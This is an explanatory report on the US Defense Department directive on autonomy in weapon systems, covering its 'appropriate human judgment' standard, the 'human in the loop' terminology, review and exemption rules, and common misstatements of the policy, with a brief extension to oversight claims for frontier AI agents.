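# Appropriate human judgment and human-in-the-loop claims, in military policy and frontier-AI oversight

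## Human judgment, human control and the three "loop" positions

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets United States policy on autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a person directing each attack. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack before the weapon carries it out, although officers, officials and journalists often say it does.

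People whose work depends on the policy also misread it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". Gregory Allen quoted the remark in a 2022 commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and replied that no Pentagon policy contained that requirement. The 2023 revision did not add one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, explains that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop".

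Nuclear weapons are the exception. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), the phrase appears nowhere else in Pentagon strategy or policy.

The wording affects which weapons are allowed. A missile that finds its own target after launch can meet the directive's standard, but it would break a rule requiring a person to approve each target.

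### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these terms is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The vocabulary comes from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The term "on the loop" came later.

A human is in the loop when a system cannot take an action until a person approves it. For example, a car approaching slow traffic might request to brake, but brake only if the driver agrees. If the car brakes by itself while the driver watches the road and can override it, the driver is on the loop. If it brakes by itself and its only passenger is asleep in the back with no controls, the human is out of the loop.

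Which of these labels applies depends on where the speaker draws the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes switching on the cruise control and steering the car, but on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, by contrast, argues in his book *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine, so on his reading the phrase rules out no weapon.

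The labels also don't measure how well the person decides. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator formally approves the action by certifying the target, but has very little time to do so. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described pressing a button at the limit of human reaction time, and reports that some analysts would class such an operator as out of the loop.

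DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the loop terms, and Horowitz suggests that it may be time to do so for autonomous weapons. The terms remain usable if the speaker names the action. "A human is in the loop" means very little unless the speaker adds, for example, that the gun cannot fire at a target until the operator approves it, which an outsider can check.

### The Pentagon's three weapon categories

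The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is or whether it can steer or navigate itself. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that can circle an area for up to nine hours, counts as autonomous because it waits for radar emissions that match its library and attacks their source. Allen points out that a weapon can be autonomous in this sense with traditional software and no machine learning.

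The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, pairs the categories with the loop terms in the usual way:

| Category | What the weapon does | Usual loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
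| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself once a person has activated it | Out of the loop |

The pairing helps as a first orientation, but it fails in several places.

Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. The crew picks the target and then relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on. A person is in the loop when the target is chosen, but nobody approves the final lock. One choice can also cover many targets if they form a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026 after the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, tests this definition with the example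 of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original human selection still covers each tank that the swarm then hunts down.

Conversely, an "autonomous" weapon is not always out of the loop. The Pentagon defines operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, so a person may well be watching an autonomous weapon with the power to override it. The last row of the table describes all autonomous weapons, not only those that are out of the loop.

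Human involvement also depends on how a military chooses to operate a weapon. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in practice makes the final decision on whether to attack. The drone may be capable of more independence than its users allow. A claim about human involvement can therefore be true under current operating procedure but become false after a change of settings or orders, even if the hardware stays the same.

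### The levels at which a person can decide

Horowitz blames much of the confusion on speakers who mix up decisions at different levels of command. It helps to separate five of them:

1. Designing and approving the system: engineers settle what it can do and what it will show its operator, and officials decide whether to buy and field it.
2. Authorising the mission: a commander decides to use force, for a purpose, in a place and within limits.
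3. Activating the system: an operator launches the missile or switches the gun to automatic.
4. Approving a single action: a person agrees to this attack on this target.
5. Stopping it: a person calls off an action or shuts the system down.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, shows how a weapon can be used with human judgment but without direct human control. A human normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than a human could and nobody approves the individual shots. Horowitz finds human judgment at the command level, in authorising the gun to protect the ship, and at the tactical level, in the operator's decision to switch modes.

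He then imagines a next-generation air-to-air missile in a place where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which finds its target with image-recognition software. No one can overrule it after launch. Horowitz counts this as human judgment too, because an accountable person decided to use force and chose that weapon. Under his interpretation, judgment can occur entirely at the first three levels, but people who hear "human in the loop" usually picture the fourth.

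Decisions at the design level are easy to overlook because the people who made them are absent when something goes wrong. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigators blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli uses the case to argue that focusing on the human in the loop shifts blame from the people who built and introduced the equipment to the operator.

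### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and some states favour a rival standard, meaningful human control. Its supporters usually want a person to have closer control of each weapon or attack, and they want that control to be more than a formality. The advocacy group Article 36 argued in 2014 that someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, has no meaningful control over the weapon. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed human is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate.

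In US policy, human judgment applies to the decision to use force. The Congressional Research Service describes it as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, which does not require manual control. Meaningful human control is usually understood to apply to the weapon or the particular attack. The US government has consistently opposed that phrase because, according to Horowitz, it implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons already in service have, and unguided weapons have even less.

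That objection is strong against a demand for continuous control, since no one steers a fire-and-forget missile after launch. It has less force against the version DiNapoli defends. He would count control that people exert during development, testing and use, and he thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed form. Under a definition that broad, the two standards are similar. The camps still disagree about whether a commander who set the limits in advance has done enough when the machine later picks the target. Neither phrase settles that by itself, and the meaning of "appropriate" is also disputed.

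Close control does not guarantee a correct decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, his men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos thinks an AI system able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a human to make the lethal decision in close ground combat. His case supports the limited claim that human approval means a person has judged the action and will answer for it, but separate evidence is needed to show that the judgment is good.

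### Frontier AI and AI agents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the agents that developers build on them. The same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or analyse an image. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might run a command, check the result, choose the next command and continue until the task is finished.

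The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover civilian agents. It excludes even the military's own autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An oversight commitment is a promise that people will supervise, review or be able to stop an AI system. For frontier AI, these commitments come from laws, contracts and company policies. They often use the loop vocabulary, and they can be vague in the same way.

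All five levels have a civilian counterpart. For example, a business might use an agent to maintain its software. A developer decides to release the model, a manager at the business allows the agent to change the live system, and an engineer starts it on a task. The agent may or may not need approval before it deletes a database. Someone may be able to stop the deletion partway through, or may only learn of it the next morning. The business could truthfully claim "human oversight" based on the manager's permission alone, while its customers imagine an engineer checking every risky command.

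Agents also make the relevant loop harder to identify. DiNapoli expects this difficulty to grow as AI becomes more general and adaptive, because one system will perform many tasks that once required separate tools. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that agentic AI changes the structure, tempo and location of human decisions. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fit in the Pentagon's categories, which classify individual weapons. Military policy and frontier-AI oversight already overlapped in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic publicly clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

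### The question to put to an oversight claim

The useful question about either a missile or a software agent is who decides what, when they decide it, what they know at the time, and what power they have to stop it.

In Horowitz's hypothetical missile example, a commander decides to use force on a mission and an operator decides to launch. Both act on what they know before the missile has found its target, and neither can call it back. Readers may find that arrangement acceptable or alarming, but they can see who decides what, when they decide it, and whether they can reverse it. The statement "a human oversees the agent" leaves these details unspecified. The overseer could be an engineer who reads each command before it runs and has the authority to refuse it, or a manager who receives a weekly summary.

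## Establishing what the Pentagon directive says

### Which version is in force

The version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023 appears still to be in force, although its replacement is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and three months later there was still no sign of a published revision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December article on plans for a new drone and robotics command, did not mention one.

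The lack of any mention of a revision in a news story is weak evidence that none exists, and the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. But an order to update a directive does not cancel the existing text. In a letter to the Pentagon a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) treated the 2023 version as its "core" policy document and asked how the update would protect troops and civilians.

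The memorandum leaves the Pentagon free to keep the existing human-judgment standard word for word or rewrite it. The paragraph ordering the update does not mention human judgment. It requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, and it requires consistency with the memorandum's general policy. That policy favours removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and calls for military AI that is "steerable, and controllable", where controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

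Anyone who relies on the directive should check its date first, because the cancelled version is easy to mistake for the current one. A copy of the cancelled text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) with administrative changes from May 2017, has a nearly identical official web address. The first page of the current text has the January 2023 date and a notice that it cancels the 2012 version. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list, gives each directive's issue date and the date of any later change.

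The phrase "human operator" in a definition is a sign of the old text, because the 2023 version shortened it to "operator". The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer correctly names 2023 as the latest version but still quotes the definitions with the older phrase. The meaning is the same here, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person. As a further check, a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

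### A duty on design

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "designed to allow" the people in charge to exercise appropriate human judgment. A weapon meets this clause if it gives them the opportunity. Other clauses cover whether they use it.

A weapon that passes its design review can still be used improperly, and the directive sets separate duties for its use. Under paragraph 1.2.b, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Paragraph 2.12 also requires commanders of forces in the field to use each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Suppose an air-defence gun shows its operator every approaching object and has a working hold-fire switch, but the operator turns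 away from the screen and lets the gun run. The design may still comply with the directive, but the operator may have broken paragraph 1.2.b.

The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". The directive repeats the standard in the duties of the organisations that develop weapons, including their duty to certify operators, and at both stages of senior review, without defining it. At the first stage, officials must verify that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase the 2012 version lacked. This wording supports Horowitz's reading that a commander can exercise the required judgment while planning a mission, before the weapon has found a target, but it doesn't specify how much planning is enough.

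Paragraph 2.9 assigns the design duty to the military departments, US Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants acquisition and "service-like" authorities for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it plans to have in initial operation by October 2027. The directive covers every part of the department, but paragraph 2.9 does not give such a command the specific duties of a weapon developer, so an update may need to add it to the list.

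### Limits of time and area

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) contains the most concrete restriction on what a weapon may do by itself. The weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

For example, a commander might send a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for radar vehicles for 30 minutes. If it finds nothing in that time, it has to stop searching or get an extension from its operator. If jamming has cut the radio link, it has to stop. This rule is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human in the loop, but the weapon needs a person's input only to continue beyond the limit.

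The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive limited the timeframe of an engagement but not its area, and it required the weapon only to "seek" input. The new verb, "obtain", is stricter, because a weapon that sends a request and gets no reply has sought input without obtaining it.

The clause sets no maximum area or duration. A commander could intend a search of several days across a whole province, and a weapon that stayed within those bounds would comply. Compliance can be tested only if someone records the intention. An assessor can then ask for the recorded area, duration and target description, and for test results that show what the weapon does at each boundary. A drone that cannot determine its position may leave its area without detecting the error. Some of the tests should therefore take place with the radio link cut and satellite navigation jammed, since the directive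 requires weapons to work against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

### What operators must understand and be able to switch off

The interface between operator and weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators", with transparent feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The 2023 text adds that the interface might, for example, clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This addresses a common source of accidents, in which the operator expects the system to perform a task that the system leaves to the operator.

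These duties are easier to inspect than the judgment standard, but they are still loose. An assessor can see whether a status display exists, but the directive does not specify how quickly an operator must understand it, how often an operator may misread it, or how many weapons one person may supervise. A procedure for deactivating functions also does not necessarily let operators call off an attack already under way. A crew might be able to switch off a launcher's automatic mode but not recall a missile it has just fired.

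Developers must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. They must also periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. The directive doesn't specify a number of training hours or a pass mark.

Weapons that use AI must also be consistent with the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020. One of them, "governable", includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle does not specify whether "deployed systems" means a single missile in flight or the whole stock in service. The first reading appears to rule out Horowitz's hypothetical missile, which nobody can overrule after launch. Under the second, the missile could comply, because the Pentagon could withdraw the stock after a bad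 result. An assessor should find out which reading the developer used.

### Definitions that decide hard cases

Several glossary entries do as much work as the policy clauses.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 version used without defining. The 2023 glossary limits it to a discrete group. An operator who picks out four vehicles at a crossroads has probably selected such a group, but an operator who loads the appearance of a tank model into a drone and sends it to find examples has not. The drone is therefore autonomous and may need senior review, while the weapon in the first case may not need it. The glossary does not specify how long a selection lasts or how far a group can disperse before it stops being the same group, so the scattered tank formation in Just Security's example is hard to classify.

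The directive also uses different tests to define its two main categories. It defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon by intent, as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone whose software can choose its own targets fits both definitions if its owners intend to use it only on targets they have chosen. The exemption from senior review also depends on intent, because it covers a semi-autonomous weapon only if developers did not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Records of what the developers intended are therefore important evidence, as are any later changes to the software or the orders.

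The directive's entry on "failure" covers human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as malfunctions. Designers therefore have to consider, for example, that an operator might misread a confusing display and attack the wrong vehicle. The same entry, however, weakens the duty to "minimize" failures. Since 2023 it has defined minimising as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That is sensible for a weapon, but the directive does not define an acceptable level.

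An operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This implies that a person must be able to stop the weapon in less time than it needs to do unacceptable damage. The glossary gives neither time and does not define unacceptable damage. Operators must also be able to intervene when the weapon has failed, so a stop command that depends on the software that crashed would not satisfy the definition.

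Because this is a definition, it does not require every autonomous weapon to have such an override. A weapon without one is allowed if it passes senior review. But some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from that review, so developers have a reason to claim that label. An override that works too slowly to prevent the damage would undermine the claim to an exemption.

### Senior review

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

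"Formal development" begins at a checkpoint called Milestone B in a major acquisition programme, and after a preliminary design review in other programmes, so engineers may already have made many design decisions before the first senior review. "Fielding" means making the weapon available for operational use, which includes prototypes but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A military unit that takes an experimental drone into combat has therefore fielded it, even if the programme calls the deployment an experiment.

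Each review has seven criteria, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development (4.1.c) | Before fielding (4.1.d) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities people need to exercise it | The weapon, interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps to the intended limits, ends the engagement or obtains operator input | No separate criterion |
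| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate criterion |
| Failures and tampering | The design addresses them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
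| Training and interface | No separate criterion | Users have adequate training, an understandable display and clear on/off procedures |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The first review mostly concerns a design and a set of plans. In the second, before fielding, the approvers must verify that the weapon and its training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. An assessor can therefore ask who the operators were in the demonstration, how many attacks they faced at once, what went wrong in the scenario and how they responded. The directive does not prescribe a method or a passing score, so two weapons could pass on very different evidence.

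The second list has no separate item for time and area or for risks to non-targets. The general policy on time and area still applies, but a fielding approval alone does not show that the approvers considered time and area again.

An approved weapon that is later modified needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the approvers considered. The directive gives no measure of what counts as substantial, so developers who update software often must judge whether each update needs fresh approval. Developers must also test any change made after initial operational testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features.

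The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, created in 2023, supports the officials who approve weapons and can advise a military service on whether its weapon needs review, but it does not approve weapons. One person told Breaking Defense that under the directive's earlier version, it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do" or whom to talk to about starting a review.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a particular weapon went through the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any specific system. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming." Congress should know more, because a law for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report,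 through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attack, and that select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
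3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The ship-defence role of the Phalanx gun fits the second group.

An exempt weapon avoids only the two additional approvals. It still has to meet the policy in paragraph 1.2.a, pass ordinary tests and undergo legal review. Paragraph 2.2.b directs the acquisition under secretary to make sure that Pentagon guidance requires a written determination that a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. If a contractor claims that its weapon "didn't need review", this determination is the document to request. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify the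 weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

Paragraph 4.2 lets any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review for a weapon that requires it, in "cases of urgent military need". The paragraph does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. Since fiscal year 2026, the law has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

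The 2012 waiver could not set aside the legal review, but the 2023 waiver has no such exception. This change may matter less in practice than it appears to, because the 2023 waiver covers only the senior-review requirements in section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires legal review of the acquisition or modification of these weapons. A weapon fielded under a waiver must also still meet the human-judgment standard in paragraph 1.2.a, although the senior officials need not have verified that it does.

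### What falls outside the directive

Seven kinds of system are outside the directive altogether:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions are unsurprising, such as the one for wire-guided missiles, which a person steers all the way to the target. Others leave out systems with large consequences. For example, the directive does not require software that attacks an enemy's computer network by itself to allow appropriate human judgment, although other law and policy may apply. The last item, added in 2023, excludes the military's office software and logistics tools as well as civilian AI agents. The directive therefore does not bind a company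 that says its agents "follow the Pentagon standard", even if the company has borrowed the directive's wording.

The directive's scope is hardest to determine for software that recommends targets. An unarmed drone could find a vehicle, a program could rank it as a target and a separate gun could fire at it. The directive clearly covers the gun if it is an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Whether it also covers the program depends on the meaning of "weapon system", which is defined in the Pentagon's general dictionary rather than in the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat this whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. Gallego also asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. Until the update addresses this, an assessor should ask whether a claim of compliance covers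 the targeting software or only the weapon.

### Who is supposed to supply the numbers

The directive contains almost no figures for human oversight, but it requires particular officials to develop measurable requirements. Under paragraph 2.3, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy and "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI parts of these weapons. For AI, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must develop concrete, testable requirements for the ethical principles and the strategy that implements them. Paragraph 2.8 repeats that duty and requires the AI officer to set policy on what makes a requirement testable.

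None of these clauses specifically requires a testable definition of appropriate human judgment. The closest is the work on the ethical principles, because the first principle, "responsible", has personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A full set of requirements for that principle might specify how much warning an operator needs or how many wrong recommendations the operator must catch. The directive does not guarantee that anyone will write such requirements, but it identifies the offices an assessor should ask. A programme that claims compliance should be able to produce the requirements it was tested against.

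### What changed from 2012

Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare also found it much the same in substance. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and agreed that it did not radically change the policy. The main standard did keep its wording, but some smaller edits matter more to someone checking a weapon.

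The 2012 directive required tests and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The current version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more realistic, because no test programme can cover every battlefield, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The old text also had an explicit rule for lost communications. If an uncrewed aircraft carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its link, the weapon was not allowed to start selecting targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits this rule, though its categories still partly cover the case. A weapon intended to select its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior review, while one that does so by mistake has failed. Because no single clause now addresses lost links, an assessor should request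 a test with the link cut.

The current directive changes which defensive weapons are exempt from senior review. The 2012 version excluded weapons "selecting humans as targets" from the exemption, and the current version limits it to materiel targets. But the current version also extends the exemption to networked defences located away from the base they protect and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, so more weapons can now qualify without senior approval. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people, though both require senior review for them. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

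Other additions to the 2012 criteria made the review more demanding. The approvers must now consider risks to non-targets, monitoring after fielding, rapid reprogramming and the AI principles.

### The main clauses and their thresholds

In this table, "yes" means that someone with access to the records could check whether the duty was met without first deciding what is appropriate, acceptable or sufficient. "Developers" are the military departments, US Special Operations Command and the defense agencies.

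| Clause | Duty | Duty-holder | Measurable threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a, 2.9.a | Design weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Developers | No |
| 1.2.a(1)(b) | Keep engagements within intended time, area and other limits; otherwise terminate or obtain operator input | Developers | Only after a commander or operator records the limits |
| 1.2.a(1)(c), "failure" | Minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Developers | No; "acceptable levels" has no figure |
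| 1.2.a(3), 2.9.b(6) | Provide an understandable interface, status feedback and on/off procedures | Developers | Partly; their presence is checkable, but there is no time or error limit |
| 1.2.b | Use weapons with appropriate care and within the law and rules of engagement | People who authorise, direct or operate them | No for "appropriate care"; the other rules may set limits |
| 1.2.c, 4.1 | Approve non-exempt autonomous weapons before formal development and before fielding | Under secretaries and the vice chairman | Yes for the two approvals; no for most of the criteria |
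| 2.2.b | Ensure that guidance requires written grounds for an exemption | Acquisition under secretary | Yes |
| 2.3, 2.8 | Develop testable requirements, including risk and reliability thresholds | Research under secretary; chief digital and AI officer | Not in the directive; these officials must supply them |
| 2.9.b(7) | Certify that operators have been trained to exercise human judgment | Developers | Yes for the certificate; no for the quality of the training |
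| 2.12.a, 2.12.c | Use weapons in line with their approval, and get new approval before leaving an exemption | Combatant commanders | Partly; it depends on how precise the approval is |
| 4.2 | Waive senior review only in cases of urgent military need | Deputy secretary, on request | No; "urgent" has no definition and the waiver no time limit |
| "Operator-supervised" | Let operators stop engagements before unacceptable damage | Developers that claim this category | No; the entry gives neither a time nor a level of damage |

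## Checking public descriptions against the directive

Checking a public statement about the directive means finding the clause it relies on and seeing which weapons, stage and people that clause covers. Statements by officers, officials and journalists tend to go wrong in one or more of four ways.

### Judgment mistaken for approval of each shot

The clearest example is Colonel Pelini's 2021 remark that a person must "authorize the engagement". Paragraph 1.2.a requires only a design that allows appropriate human judgment.

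CSIS also cites an April 2021 remark by General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. Murray said that for a lethal effect against another human, "you have to have a human in that ...". His remark is less clearly wrong, because he was describing where he personally drew the line, which he called "well within our current policies", and an officer can be stricter than the directive. A commander who authorises a mission is also arguably part of the process. Breaking Defense made the plainer error when it reported that the requirement was "official Defense Department policy".

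Press descriptions from 2026 are looser. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes the directive as requiring "human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons". Most readers would take that to mean someone watches the weapon while it operates, which the directive does not require. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* comes closer with "human judgment before lethal force is applied", but "before" could mean a second before the shot or the day before. The retired Air Force general David Deptula accurately told Task & Purpose that the standard is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

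Paragraph 1.2.a(3) of the Department of Defense directive regulates displays and controls, and it applies equally to weapons that the directive defines as able to select targets without an operator. It introduces these interface rules as a way for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". Someone who read only that line could misread it to mean that an operator decides on every target.

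### A review mistaken for a ban

In 2025 Horowitz listed three myths about the directive: that it prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop at the tactical level, and that it restricts research, experiments and prototypes.

Pelini's remark that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" also contained the first myth. His office worked on defences against small drones, and the directive exempted many such defences from senior review if an operator supervised them. An unsupervised base-defence gun would have needed senior approval, but the directive did not forbid it.

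A similar mistake appears in careful writing. Just Security suggests that on a "natural reading" of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. But the directive sets out how officials can approve such a weapon, not whether they have done so. Gregory Allen told ABC News that the military has no policy against developing new offensive autonomous weapons that use AI, only extra technical and procedural scrutiny for them (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evidently does not think there is a ban either, since he said in April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do" (Defense One, 2026).

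Horowitz slightly overstates his correction of the third myth when he writes that nothing in the directive regulates research and development, prototyping or experimentation. A team can build and test a prototype without senior approval, because the first review comes later. But paragraph 1.1 applies the directive to "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment", and the human-judgment standard imposes a duty on designers. A team that builds a prototype with no usable operator display may have to redesign it before the first review.

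### A rule for some weapons mistaken for a rule for all

US policy does promise a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. The sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covers actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as those critical to executing it, so the promise extends beyond the launch order to at least some of the warning and analysis the president receives. The sentence does not specify which actions are critical. Horowitz finds the phrase "human in the loop" awkward even here, but thinks it arguably makes sense because of the weapons' destructive power and the need to be clear that decisions are made at the highest level.

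People sometimes describe conventional weapons in terms that fit only nuclear ones. In April 2026, *Time* asked President Trump about AI and lethal decisions. He said, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it", and called it a decision "that a president has to make". Presidents decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they do not approve each shot from a ship's gun, and no Pentagon policy requires anyone else to approve each one.

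Congress may turn part of the nuclear policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

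### A commander's decision mistaken for an operator's

In a written statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, a Defense Department official said the department makes sure that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is defensible if it means that a commander authorises each mission. But the official also said that, according to Directive 3000.09, an operator has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not say this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts it, unless an operator who switches the weapon on and then has no further part counts as "in the loop".

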